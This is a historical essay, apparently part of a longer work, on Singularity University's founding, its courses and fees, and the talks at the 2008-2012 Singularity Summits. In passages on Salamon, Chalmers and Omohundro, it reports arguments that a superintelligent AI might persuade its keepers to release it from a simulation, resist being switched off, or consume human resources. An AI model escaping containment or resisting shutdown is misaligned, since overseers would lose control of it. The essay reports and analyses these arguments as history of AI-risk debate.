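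The arrangement let in critics whom a campaign would have left out, and it drew an audience that probably neither Kurzweil's readers nor the Institute's supporters could have supplied alone. But it gave nobody a reason to settle their disagreements. *Seminal singularity and AGI events* (2006), an attendee's account, describes the Stanford speakers as "siloed", without a shared vocabulary. Yudkowsky's 2007 talk on the three schools supplied some shared terms, but reporters did not always use them. Fox News' *Scientists fear day computers become smarter than humans* grouped everyone together as "singularists", described Yudkowsky's fear of a hostile self-improving machine, and gave Kurzweil's date for the singularity as 2029 instead of 2045.

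The Institute had not settled the matter either. At the 2007 summit, Goertzel, its director of research, gave a talk on how to reach a good outcome, called *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try*. He planned to release self-improving AIs into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where the residents could teach them as they would children or pets. Yudkowsky's second talk that weekend was *The Challenge of Friendly AI*.

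## The founding of Singularity University, 2007 to 2009

In November 2007, two months after the second Summit, a group met to explore the idea of a university inspired by *The Singularity Is Near*. The date comes from an early FAQ on the university's website, quoted in Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. Singularity University opened in June 2009 in rented space at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It gave no degrees or exams. It taught graduate students and executives about what it called "exponential technologies", fields such as computing and biotechnology whose performance it expected to keep doubling. The Singularity Institute was not among its founders, though several people were active in both.

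### From a book to a meeting at NASA

The idea for the university came from Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation, a body that offers prizes for feats such as building a private spacecraft. He read Kurzweil's book while trekking in Chile, according to Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012). He then gave it to Robert Richards, with whom he had started the International Space University in 1987. That university runs a summer crash course on all aspects of space for people from many professions. In Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009), a first-hand report on Singularity University's first summer, Richards recalled that the two men had considered adding Kurzweil's ideas to the space course. They decided the subject was big enough for its own university.

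Diamandis told the magazine that he approached Kurzweil in late 2007 and that "he got it right away". The university's account, *Who founded Singularity?*, says he made the pitch at a dinner. Unreasonable Group's *Singularity University* dates the proposal to April 2007, which may be when Diamandis first had the idea. A video, *The Conception of Singularity University* (Diamandis, 2008), shows the two men discussing it on a panel at ideaCity, a Canadian conference, in 2008. By mid-2008 they had hired two people to plan the university and organise a founding conference.

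The conference took place at Ames on 20 September 2008. The organisers asked the guests to keep it secret, and the technology writer Nicholas Carr made fun of this on his blog, Rough Type, writing, "The last thing you want to do is frighten the humans." An IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, had posted a short, friendly note about the day, which soon vanished from his website. Carr had also obtained the group photograph, which he thought looked like "the New Age wing of the military-industrial complex".

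Carr's list of speakers includes Kurzweil, Google's co-founder Larry Page, the director of Ames, a Cisco executive, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing. One reader described the guests as "big grant makers and big grant seekers". Another guessed that the group was waiting to announce the university at "their annual Singularity Summit" that Saturday. The Summit belonged to the Institute, so this reader took the two organisations for one.

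### Google's condition and NASA's lease

Kurzweil announced the university on 3 February 2009 at TED, an invitation-only conference in Long Beach. In the talk, *A university for the coming singularity* (Kurzweil, 2009), he said the founders' goal had been to bring together leaders in the fast-growing information technologies. He said Page then made "an impassioned speech" at the organising meeting, asking them to devote the study to major problems facing humanity and promising Google's backing if they did. Kurzweil said they had done as Page asked.

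The university's changing mission statement partly supports this story. Diamandis had told the September meeting that the university would guide technologies "to the best benefit of humanity and its environment", a charitable but vague aim. By February the aim was to address "humanity's grand challenges", according to the launch press release, SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009). The founders named energy, the environment, disease and poverty as challenges, and the last third of the summer course had become a group project on one of them. The founders' good intentions probably did not come from Page, but he seems to have made them build the course around those intentions.

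Google became the first "Corporate Founder". Digital Trends' *From Google And NASA, Singularity U* put its gift at $1 million, four times the minimum for that title. The venture capital firm ePlanet Ventures joined next. In Huffington Post's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis also thanked twelve "Associate Founders", individuals who gave money, time or useful introductions. They included the software entrepreneur Barney Pell, the writer Sonia Arrison and the broadcaster Moses Znaimer, who ran ideaCity.

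NASA's role was smaller than the publicity suggested. NASA (2009) announced a lease on part of the research park at Ames and, in the same news release, named Pete Worden, the director of Ames, as one of the university's founders. Kurzweil told the TED audience that NASA and Google were backing the university, and *California Dreamin'*, in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, said the two were "bankrolling" it. NASA later added a clarification that Worden had hosted the founding conference and that he and other staff had given advice on NASA's behalf, but that no NASA employee was otherwise involved in running the university or had a personal or financial interest in it. Employees could still lecture there or enrol as students.

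The agency was therefore the school's landlord, and Worden, its local director, was friendly to the school. He welcomed the first class in June with the words "Welcome to Starfleet". The address itself was valuable to an unaccredited school whose name sounded like science fiction.

### What the courses cost

About 1,200 people applied for the first summer course, and the university took 40, from 13 countries. According to Pae's *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, Diamandis had earlier expected about 120. The nine-week course cost $25,000, but about two dozen students had scholarships. If those covered the whole fee, the class brought in around $400,000, less than half of Google's gift.

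The founders had planned shorter courses for executives from the start. In the launch press release, Diamandis promised chief executives a "forward-looking radar" for technologies that might transform their companies within five to ten years. The first nine-day course ran in November 2009. The next one, early in 2010, cost $15,000 including food, lodging and field trips, according to Richards (2009) in *Singularity University Executive Program*. A venture capitalist on a three-day course in 2012 paid $5,000. Press and Appearances' *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013) describes a seven-day course costing up to $12,000.

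| Course | Length | Fee | Fee per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer course for graduates, 2009 | 9 weeks | $25,000 | about $400 |
| Executive course, 2010 | 9 days | $15,000 | about $1,670 |
| Executive course, 2012 | 3 days | $5,000 | about $1,670 |
| Executive course, reported in 2013 | 7 days | up to $12,000 | up to about $1,710 |

Executives paid about four times as much per day as students on the summer course. The seven-day executive course had about 80 participants, so at the full price it would have brought in about $960,000, nearly as much as Google had given. The Singularity Institute had no comparable product. It sold Summit tickets, but few companies would pay thousands of dollars a day for warnings that AI might kill everyone. The university began to depend on executives several years before it changed from a nonprofit to a company.

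### The argument from scale

In the launch press release, Kurzweil justified the university by saying that "it is only these accelerating technologies that have the scale" to address humanity's major challenges. The underlying argument is that poverty, disease and the need for clean energy affect billions of people. A remedy that keeps doubling can start very small and still reach them all in time, whereas one that grows by a fixed amount each year will take too long. But people expect steady change, so leaders tend to ignore a doubling remedy while it is small. They therefore need training to recognise these technologies early and use them.

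At TED, Kurzweil illustrated the difference between linear and exponential growth by counting steps. Thirty equal steps take a person to 30, while thirty doublings lead to about a billion. He then applied this to solar power, which he said was doubling every two years and was eight doublings away from meeting all of humanity's energy needs. Eight doublings are a 256-fold increase, so he was assuming that solar power already met about 0.4 per cent of those needs. Solar power has since doubled nearly on schedule, a rate most people would have thought absurd, but it started from a much smaller share than he assumed and remains far short of his forecast. In 2024 solar panels produced about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of the energy people use.

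The claim that *only* such technologies have the scale is too strong. Health workers wiped out smallpox by 1980 with a kind of vaccine that dated from the 1790s, and they needed organisation, money and the cooperation of governments to do it. Many of the grand challenges are similar, and a cheaper device helps only where the lack of one is the main obstacle. The claim is more convincing for energy, where cost has been a large part of the problem.

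The argument also assumes that people who use a technology control it. This is reasonable for a solar panel or a phone, which has no goals. If the assumption holds, the main danger is misuse, and training well-meaning leaders is a sensible response. Yudkowsky and Omohundro rejected the assumption for self-improving AI, which they thought might resist its owner's control even if its purpose was harmless. If they were right, helping capable people to develop AI faster would leave less time to learn how to control it. The university's mission included helping to "facilitate the development" of exponentially advancing technologies, an aim similar to the one the Institute had begun with in 2000 and had since abandoned.

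Kurzweil still replied that people would merge with the machines. He repeated this at TED without arguing for it, and a student could accept all his claims about growth without believing in the merger.

Some of the founders and staff had little interest in that part of Kurzweil's thinking. Diamandis wrote that humans had evolved to think "locally" and "linearly", and that the university would teach them to think "globally" and "exponentially". He wanted it to complement universities such as MIT and Stanford, and hoped its graduates would compete for X Prizes. Richards wanted to "bring in virtuosos and make them generalists". He told Popular Science that the founders had discussed the drawbacks of the name, including the risk of becoming known as the "Church of Ray". Salim Ismail, the executive director, had come from Yahoo and had not read any of Kurzweil's books. The magazine's reporter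 had expected "sci-fi nerds" but found practical people who wanted to start companies, and concluded that the link with Kurzweil was mainly a way to attract attention and good teachers.

### Four projects for a billion people

Ismail chose the first class for its mix of skills, and told the Taipei Times (2009) that forty nanotechnologists would not have been a good mix. The students included a medical student, a historian of science and an adviser to the president of Israel. They began with ten hours of lectures a day on all the fields, then specialised, and spent the last third of the course in four teams. Each team had to design something that could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. The organisers called this "Ten to the Ninth Power", after the scientific notation for a billion.

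The target of a billion users in ten years follows from Kurzweil's arithmetic. A product that starts with one user needs thirty doublings to reach a billion, so it must double its users every four months to get there in ten years. A few internet services have grown at roughly that pace. A team also had to start from an existing technology, since ten years was too short to invent one.

- Gettaround let people rent out their cars while they were not using them, which for most cars is as much as 90 per cent of the time. The team built a phone application in a weekend that showed where cars were available and could unlock and start them.
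- Acasa proposed to print houses on site by squeezing concrete through a nozzle, with a one-storey house finished in two days.
- Xidar designed a system for disaster response that ran on smartphones.
- One Global Voice wanted a platform for building applications on the older 2G phone networks, which were far more common in poor countries than 3G.

Three of the four relied on mobile phones, and none depended on a breakthrough in AI. Sarah Sclarsic, the medical student on the Gettaround team, said they had chosen transport because it was "not cancer or HIV or poverty", which she described as amorphous problems that nobody really knew how to solve. The choice was sensible for someone who wanted a product by August. But disease and poverty were on Kurzweil's list of problems that exponential technologies were supposed to solve, and her team had avoided them because the technology was not the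 hard part.

The Acasa team wanted to build permanent houses for the poor with a printer that could not yet make foundations or roofs. Behrokh Khoshnevis, the professor who had invented the printer, had joined the team to improve it. When the teams presented their work to investors and other guests on 27 August, one person asked whether shantytowns had the water pipes and sewers to support so many permanent houses. Another was "awed" by the idea but thought the team's estimate of $10 million and 16 months for a prototype was optimistic.

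Diamandis regarded inexperience as an advantage. In eSchool News' *At Singularity U, tech is seen as savior* (2009), he said that breakthroughs come from young people who "don't know that they can't make it happen". The car-sharing team gave this view some support by attracting interest from venture capitalists in under two weeks, according to Terdiman's *At Singularity U., Brains Meet the Future*. The team then raised $250,000 from private investors and became a company, Getaround, which reached far fewer than a billion people in its first ten years. The method produced a business in at least one of four attempts, which is a good rate for nine weeks. The same attitude is less reassuring in someone building a technology that might be impossible to recall, but nobody in the first class was trying to do that.

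### How much the students heard about AI risk

NASA's news release listed ten fields of study. Seven were scientific or technical: computing and networks, AI and robotics, biotechnology, nanotechnology, medicine (including the enhancement of healthy people), energy and the environment, and space and the physical sciences. The other three were forecasting, business and finance, and a combined field of law, policy and ethics.

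The curriculum combined AI and robotics in one field and had no separate field for AI's dangers, though a teacher could have raised them under AI, forecasting or ethics. At TED, Kurzweil seemed to present ethics as a way to help introduce new technologies. He grouped it with policy, law, energy and entrepreneurship as areas in which students would apply the core technologies "so that people can bring these new technologies to the world".

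Some of the teachers and advisers knew the subject well. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, named Goertzel among them, and Norvig was on the faculty. But when the Popular Science reporter sat in on a forecasting workshop in the fourth week, the lesson was about dates. The teacher was Melanie Swan, a hedge-fund manager. The students nodded and went on typing when she predicted a full simulation of a human brain by 2018 and perhaps a backup copy of a person's mind before that, neither of which existed by 2018.

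The university defended itself on this point in June 2010, after the *New York Times* published a long article about it, "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday". Ismail replied on the university's blog, in *The New York Times explained* (2010), that the article was accurate but too narrow, and that the curriculum included "significant time on the risks" of accelerating technologies. His examples of risk were that spring's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the financial crisis. He also outlined the ten-week course for that summer's 80 students. It began with a week on problems such as clean water and food, followed by lectures on the technologies. The second half was all team projects. Risk had no week of its own, so the "significant time" must have been within the lectures.

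People at the Institute would have recognized Ismail's reasons for studying the technologies. He wrote that they were probably coming whether people liked them or not, and that even someone who thought the most dramatic changes unlikely should want a place to study them, because the effects would be so large. Emerson had used the first argument in 2006 to justify work on Friendly AI, and Bostrom had used the second to justify work on human extinction. Both arguments are reasons to pay attention to powerful technology, but they don't settle whether to focus on using it or on making it safe.

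The syllabus for executives was similar. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University Executive 9-Day Program* (2010) lists six topics, one of them AI and robotics. The briefings treated legal, regulatory and ethical implications as one item, alongside expected breakthroughs, leading companies and the consequences for industry. In the same month the futurist Jamais Cascio criticized the curriculum in an essay for the IEET, the think tank that Hughes ran. He thought that the courses dwelt on the spectacular and seemed to leave out dead ends, bugs and failures, so students could not learn to tell a flashy technology from an important one. His evidence was second-hand, from people who had attended, and he admitted that many of them were enthusiastic. Still, his criticism fits the syllabus, and it suggests that the curriculum neglected technological failure in general, which would leave students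 poorly prepared to think about how a very powerful technology such as AI might fail.

The most detailed account of a course from these years is the Mail & Guardian's report on the three-day course of 2012, held at a film studio in Los Angeles. Speakers did talk about danger. Dan Barry, a former astronaut who taught robotics, showed videos of military robots and said that people would eventually be too slow to control them, so armies would make them autonomous. He added, "And where does that end? Terminator." The geneticist Craig Venter warned that amateurs might one day make the Ebola virus. Simon Levene, the venture capitalist who had paid $5,000 to attend, thought the course was good value but complained that "very real ethical and regulatory issues" were being "glossed over". He wanted international oversight because he trusted neither markets nor governments with so much power.

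Barry came closest to the Institute's worry, but he was talking about weapons that people would deliberately set loose, while the Institute was worried about a machine with an innocent purpose and the wrong goals. Later in the course, Diamandis asked the scientists for their predictions for the next five to twenty years. Thrun, who had shown his driverless car at the first Summit, said that AI's abilities would become indistinguishable from those of humans. He expected most jobs to disappear and predicted "an explosion" in art and music.

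## What was argued at the Summits of 2008 to 2012

Diamandis announced Singularity University in October 2008 at the third Singularity Summit, three months before Kurzweil presented it at TED. The Daily Grail listed the announcement among the main points of the day. Singularity University bought the conference from the Institute four years later.

### Tickets, organisers and press

The third Summit was a one-day event on 25 October 2008 at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. Bruce Klein, one of the organisers, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* that registration was limited to 500 (Klein, 2008). *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008* lists the other organisers as Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein and Jonas Lamis (Modha, 2009).

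The Institute now wanted the conference to raise money. Yudkowsky announced the meeting in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) and warned readers that they would have to pay, because the earlier Summits had succeeded with the media but not as fundraisers. According to a comment under the post, the Stanford meeting had cost $110,000, and ticket sales in 2007 had brought in only $50,000. At $50 each, that is about 1,000 tickets, which fits the highest estimate of attendance that year. For 2008, Thiel and other donors promised two dollars for every dollar spent on tickets, so the Institute would receive three times the price of each ticket.

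A weekend ticket for the next Summit, in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009, cost $498. More than 800 people came, according to *Machine Intelligence*, Myers's (2009) report for *Forbes*. If all of them had paid full price, the Institute would have taken in nearly $400,000 before costs.

Emerson had left by then. Michael Vassar became the Institute's president in February 2009, and Amy Willey was executive producer of the last three Summits, according to Timelines. These took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010, in New York on 15 and 16 October 2011, and in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012. MIRI put the usual attendance at over 800 and said *TIME* magazine had covered the 2010 meeting in a front-page article. Organisers in Melbourne held spin-off conferences in 2010, 2011 and 2012.

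The Institute described the Summit's purpose broadly. In its 2008 announcement, it said it wanted to build "a visionary community" for dialogue and action on complex, long-term issues. The 2009 press release, which McCabe (2009) posted as *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, repeated this and added that the conference was about understanding "increasing intelligence and accelerating change". Both statements fit Kurzweil's subject at least as well as the Institute's. The subtitle of the 2008 meeting did, however, include "Risk", between "Opportunity" and "Leadership".

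### A count of the talks

MIRI's list of talks has 108 entries for these five Summits, including panels and introductions. The table sorts them by main subject. An entry counts as AI danger if its title, or an account of what the speaker said, is mainly about harm AI might do or how to prevent it. It counts as benefits if it is mainly about longer life, better health, enhanced minds and bodies, or some other good that technology is meant to bring. Talks on how to build AI, or when it will arrive, count as neither.

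| Summit | Entries | AI danger | Benefits or life extension | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose, 2008 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| New York, 2009 | 31 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| San Francisco, 2010 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| New York, 2011 | 24 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| San Francisco, 2012 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 108 | 7 | 20 | 81 |

Most of these judgements rest on titles alone, and another person would make some of them differently. Five entries under "neither" may have discussed danger at some length: Goertzel's and Chalmers's talks in 2009, the novelist David Brin's in 2011, and Vinge's and Armstrong's in 2012. Moving all five would raise the total for danger to 12, or one entry in nine. The list also leaves out Ned Seeman, who spoke on DNA in 2009 and appears in the programme that Ross reproduced in *Singularity Summit 2009*, and several people whom the Institute had announced for 2008, including Yudkowsky.

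Even so, danger was a minor subject. The 2007 programme had at least four talks on it among 25 entries, by Omohundro, Hall, Hughes and Yudkowsky. There were seven in the next five years, five of them by the Institute's staff. The writer Marshall Brain gave one of the others, on robots and unemployment, and the robot designer David Hanson gave the other, on friendly AI. Yudkowsky's 2010 talk, "Simplified humanism and positive futurism", is in the benefits column.

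Nearly three times as many entries were about benefits as about danger, but three-quarters were about neither. Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence, Irene Pepperberg on animal intelligence, and Demis Hassabis, later the head of Google DeepMind, on what AI could learn from neuroscience. The Summit had become a general science conference with an interest in AI, which helps explain the later complaint that it was off-topic for the Institute.

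### The Institute's case in 2009

Anna Salamon, a former NASA researcher who had joined the Institute's staff, gave the first full talk in New York, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. She made four claims. The first was that intelligence can transform the world, because things are rarely arranged in the best possible way for anyone's goals, and a cleverer agent finds more ways to rearrange them.

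Her second claim was that an intelligence explosion may be sudden. Building the first digital mind would be hard, but it could then be copied like any other file. If the program ran on an ordinary computer, there could soon be billions of copies, some earning money and some doing AI research. Its makers could also test a change in minutes, whereas raising a human being takes about twenty years.

Salamon's third claim was that an uncontrolled explosion would kill everyone, because people, and the air and soil they depend on, consist of matter that a machine could use for something else. She argued that a machine that wanted trading partners could design better ones than humans. Nor could people count on being ignored, as humans ignore ants, because humans have left less and less of nature alone as they have found uses for it. Her fourth claim was that a controlled explosion could save everything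 people care about. Although nobody can predict what all possible minds would do, engineers need to design only one that they can predict.

Salamon's argument is weakest where it moves from possible machines to likely ones. She argued that almost any goal would be fatal unless someone had chosen it with great care. But engineers do not pick goals at random, and the goals they would choose might be much safer than most. Her answer was that they would have to get it right the first time, so a slightly wrong goal could be as bad as a very wrong one. That answer depends on her second claim, since a slow intelligence explosion would leave time for corrections.

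Salamon told the audience that she would not use Moore's law or any other model of accelerating change. Someone could therefore reject all of Kurzweil's curves and still accept her argument. Accepting the curves didn't commit anyone to her argument either, since an exponential curve gives no information about a machine's goals.

She also gave the last talk of the weekend, a rough calculation of what research on AI risk is worth. Ari Schulman, blogging from the meeting for The New Atlantis (2009), recorded her figures as a 7 per cent risk and 7 billion lives, which give an expected loss of 490 million lives. She concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the singularity and fund the Institute. Schulman found such estimates silly. The 7 per cent was certainly a guess, but a risk ten times smaller would still mean an expected loss of 49 million lives. The calculation is less useful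 for deciding whether to fund the Institute, because that depends on how much its work would reduce the risk.

Shortly before, Yudkowsky had explained why he thought people neglect such risks. For example, nobody remembers an extinction, and people find a detailed story more plausible than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. He asked why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence. Schulman objected in The New Atlantis that people disagree about which threats are real and need politics to settle it. He added that a society which spent everything on survival would lose sight of what it was surviving for. But Yudkowsky was complaining about the proportions, and a country could spend much more on preventing extinction without giving up things like football.

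### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, came to the same meeting as an outsider. In The New Atlantis, Schulman called Chalmers's talk "far and away the best" of the first day. In a paper on the same subject, *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), Chalmers wrote that the invitation to speak had spurred him to think further about it.

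He laid out the argument for an intelligence explosion in numbered premises, so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
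2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++, meaning AI far beyond human level, before too long. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he was claiming much less than Kurzweil. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

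Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war might do this, governments might prevent it, or people might not want to build such machines. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow. If it covered anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would amount to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

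He gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to imitate a machine closely enough to reproduce what it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on how the first AI comes about. Programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so these methods should soon lead from AI to AI+. Copying a brain is different, because making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. The New Atlantis reported that Kurzweil answered this at the Summit that evening, saying that nobody planned to stop at a copy and that engineers would learn from it how intelligence works. Chalmers's paper allows for this, so his view was close to Kurzweil's.

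The argument depends most on its third premise, which relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs one that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the forty-ninth generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Yudkowsky's *k* marks the same boundary. Chalmers supported the thesis by pointing out that a fairly small difference in ability meant Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it is about one man, and Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

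The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article for the IEET, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper defines all three and also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence. This version needs only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that matter, such as doing science or waging war. Chalmers admitted that the strength of these links is an open question.

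He expected that if anything stopped an explosion, it would be a lack of will or a deliberate effort to prevent it. He had raised the possibility of a government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the United States would not attempt a ban, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

Chalmers's view of the dangers was close to the Institute's. He contrasted David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence goes with rationality, superintelligent machines would be good without anyone having to make them so, much as Yudkowsky had assumed in 1997. Chalmers leaned towards Hume. He warned that a machine that valued scientific progress but was neutral about people could not be expected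 to keep them alive.

He suggested developing the first such machines inside a simulated world, where their makers could study them before giving them access to the real one. But he conceded that a "leakproof" simulation was impossible. An AI++ that could communicate with its keepers would be able to persuade them to let it out, and one that only had human texts to read could work out how to do so. The method might still be useful for weaker systems.

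That left the question of where humans would fit in. Chalmers listed four options:

- Extinction, which needs no comment.
- Isolation, in which people live apart from the machines. He compared this to a country that cuts itself off from progress elsewhere.
- Inferiority, in which people share a world with machines that think enormously faster. He doubted that this would work and thought it would make human lives less significant.
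- Integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

Chalmers preferred integration, which in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological brain. According to Ross's collection of press reports, he told the Summit that the way to do this was to replace neurons one at a time while the person stayed awake. This is nearly Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, but Kurzweil predicted the merger and took comfort from it, while Chalmers saw it as one of four possible outcomes, which people might have to work for.

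### Kurzweil answers his critics

Kurzweil gave a talk called "Critics of the Singularity" on the second day in New York. Much of it dealt with people who say computers will never do some particular thing, and he listed things that computers had since done. He argued against giving up risky technologies because the world would lose their benefits, only a totalitarian government could enforce a ban, and researchers would carry on in secret. He said the best protection against machines with bad values was for people to have good values now, and to discuss them more widely than among engineers.

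The New Atlantis complained that Kurzweil answered common misconceptions and avoided his strongest critics. Some of those critics were on the same programme. Salamon had argued a day earlier that a machine's goals come from its design, so a decent society could still build a lethal machine by mistake. Kurzweil's advice about values helps only if machines absorb the values of the people around them, which was the point in dispute. His case against a ban is stronger, and Emerson had used part of it in 2006 to defend the Institute's work.

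### Armstrong on the record of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute examined how well people had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in all areas. He used a database of 257 predictions, going back to the 1950s, that the Singularity Institute had assembled. Of these, 95 gave some indication of a date, and Armstrong converted each of them into a single year.

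He tested two popular theories. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. If so, the gaps between predicted dates and the predictors' expected deaths should cluster around zero, but they did not. The second is that people always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. About a third of the predictions fell in that range, whether people made them in the 1950s or the 2000s.

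Armstrong explained the poor record by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". He said anyone can estimate when the next Hollywood blockbuster will be finished, because it takes a known amount of work, but no one can say when the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, will be proved. Many forecasters, he said, argued "Moore's law, hence AGI". They predicted the grind of faster chips and skipped the insight needed to turn a fast computer into a mind. He did not name Kurzweil, who also spoke at that Summit, but the criticism applies to anyone who predicts the date of AGI from hardware trends alone. Kurzweil's partial defence is that he also projected progress in brain scanning, which was meant to supply the insight.

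Armstrong asked the audience to widen their estimates in both directions. His own 80 per cent range was 5 to 100 years (2017 to 2112). He thought philosophy had more to offer than predicted dates, and presented a modest form of what he called the Omohundro–Yudkowsky thesis, that many AGI designs could behave dangerously in unexpected ways. He argued that programmers should therefore have to convince moderate sceptics that their designs were safe, and asked why anyone who could not do so was going ahead. The table of talks lists his talk under "neither", but it was one of the clearest statements of the Institute's position at any Summit, and its argument did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

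One of his findings was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), the paper behind the talk, reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the researcher Katja Grace (2016) pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. She traced the mistake to a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how a prediction had been reached. It marked 62 predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained opinion, and the analysis had treated these as the experts' predictions and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Kurzweil and four AI researchers were in both groups. Armstrong's co-author, Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, confirmed the account, writing that he had coded the data in one way and that its meaning had then been misunderstood (Sotala, 2016).

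Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. People working on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. The finding about predictors' deaths did not use the faulty column, and the preference for dates a couple of decades away still appeared in every group except "others". Armstrong's advice to be less certain therefore stands, but he had no good evidence for telling the audience that their guesses were probably as good as an expert's.

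### What people came for

At the 2009 Summit the master of ceremonies introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there. Myers described wild applause, and Schulman thought people had come "for the man, not for the ideas". Scienceline's *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009) attributed the whole event to Kurzweil's vision. Kurzweil ran twenty minutes over his time, while every other speaker that day kept to the schedule.

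Others came for business or to socialise. Two hedge-fund managers told Myers they had flown in from London because the singularity mattered to their long-term investments. After the 2008 meeting, David Wood, who worked in the technology industry, predicted in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that long-term business plans that ignored the subject would soon look incompetent. The science blogger Razib Khan (2009) wrote in his notes on the talks that he went mostly to socialise and that, judging from the crowded coffee room, many others did too. *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) quotes Schulman's similar impression that many people were most excited during the breaks.

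The audience was more skeptical than this may suggest. Khan reported that when the engineer Itamar Arel said AGI might be about ten years away and asked for a show of hands, most people disagreed.

Several journalists' reports on the 2009 meeting show how the warnings came across to them. Stuart Fox wrote in Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) that the opening talks had given him "plenty of reasons to worry". Ronald Bailey explained the Institute's purpose accurately. According to The New Atlantis, however, Schulman heard Salamon's opening as a standard speech about promise and peril that emphasized the promise. Myers quoted Vassar's remark that humans after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish", but still concluded that the speakers seemed to have everyone's best interests at heart.

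Even the journalists who noticed the danger did not always follow the argument for it. Fox reported that the mathematician Stephen Wolfram was not worried about an AI built to discover new knowledge, since killing people would not help it to do so. Salamon had answered that point that morning by arguing that the matter in people's surroundings could be turned into more computers. Fox himself wondered whether people feared AI because they could not imagine a mind without an urge to destroy, but Salamon's argument did not depend on such an urge. Glenn Derene of *Popular Mechanics* promised to unplug any computer that began to improve itself and take a baseball bat to it, but two years earlier Omohundro had told the Summit why a machine might not let him.

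The Institute had better results with a few individuals. Chalmers took the argument into academic philosophy and later replied to 26 contributions on his paper. Thorstad (2024) still named him among the philosophers who had defended the singularity hypothesis at length. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, classed the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes as movement-building in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that together they had produced enough supporters for the Institute to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them.

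## Shared funders, speakers and audiences

At the end of 2012 Muehlhauser thought the Singularity Institute had enough supporters but too little money. Singularity University had taken in more than four times as much as the Institute in both 2010 and 2011. The two organisations shared Kurzweil, some speakers and part of their audience, but their known large donors were different.

### People active in both

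The university's tax return for 2011, which Siviq reproduces, lists Diamandis as chairman and Kurzweil, Pell and Arrison as trustees. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity University is launched!* (2009) names Goertzel and de Grey among the university's first teachers and advisers. Both also had positions at the Institute. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* describes Goertzel as the Institute's director of research, and Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) lists de Grey among its advisers.

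| Person | At the Institute or its Summit | At Singularity University |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Regular speaker; director from about 2007 to 2010 | Co-founder and trustee |
| Peter Diamandis | Summit speaker, 2008 | Co-founder and chairman |
| Ben Goertzel | Director of research, 2007 to 2010 | Teacher or adviser, 2009 |
| Aubrey de Grey | Adviser | Teacher or adviser, 2009 |
| Barney Pell | Summit speaker, 2007 | Associate founder and trustee |
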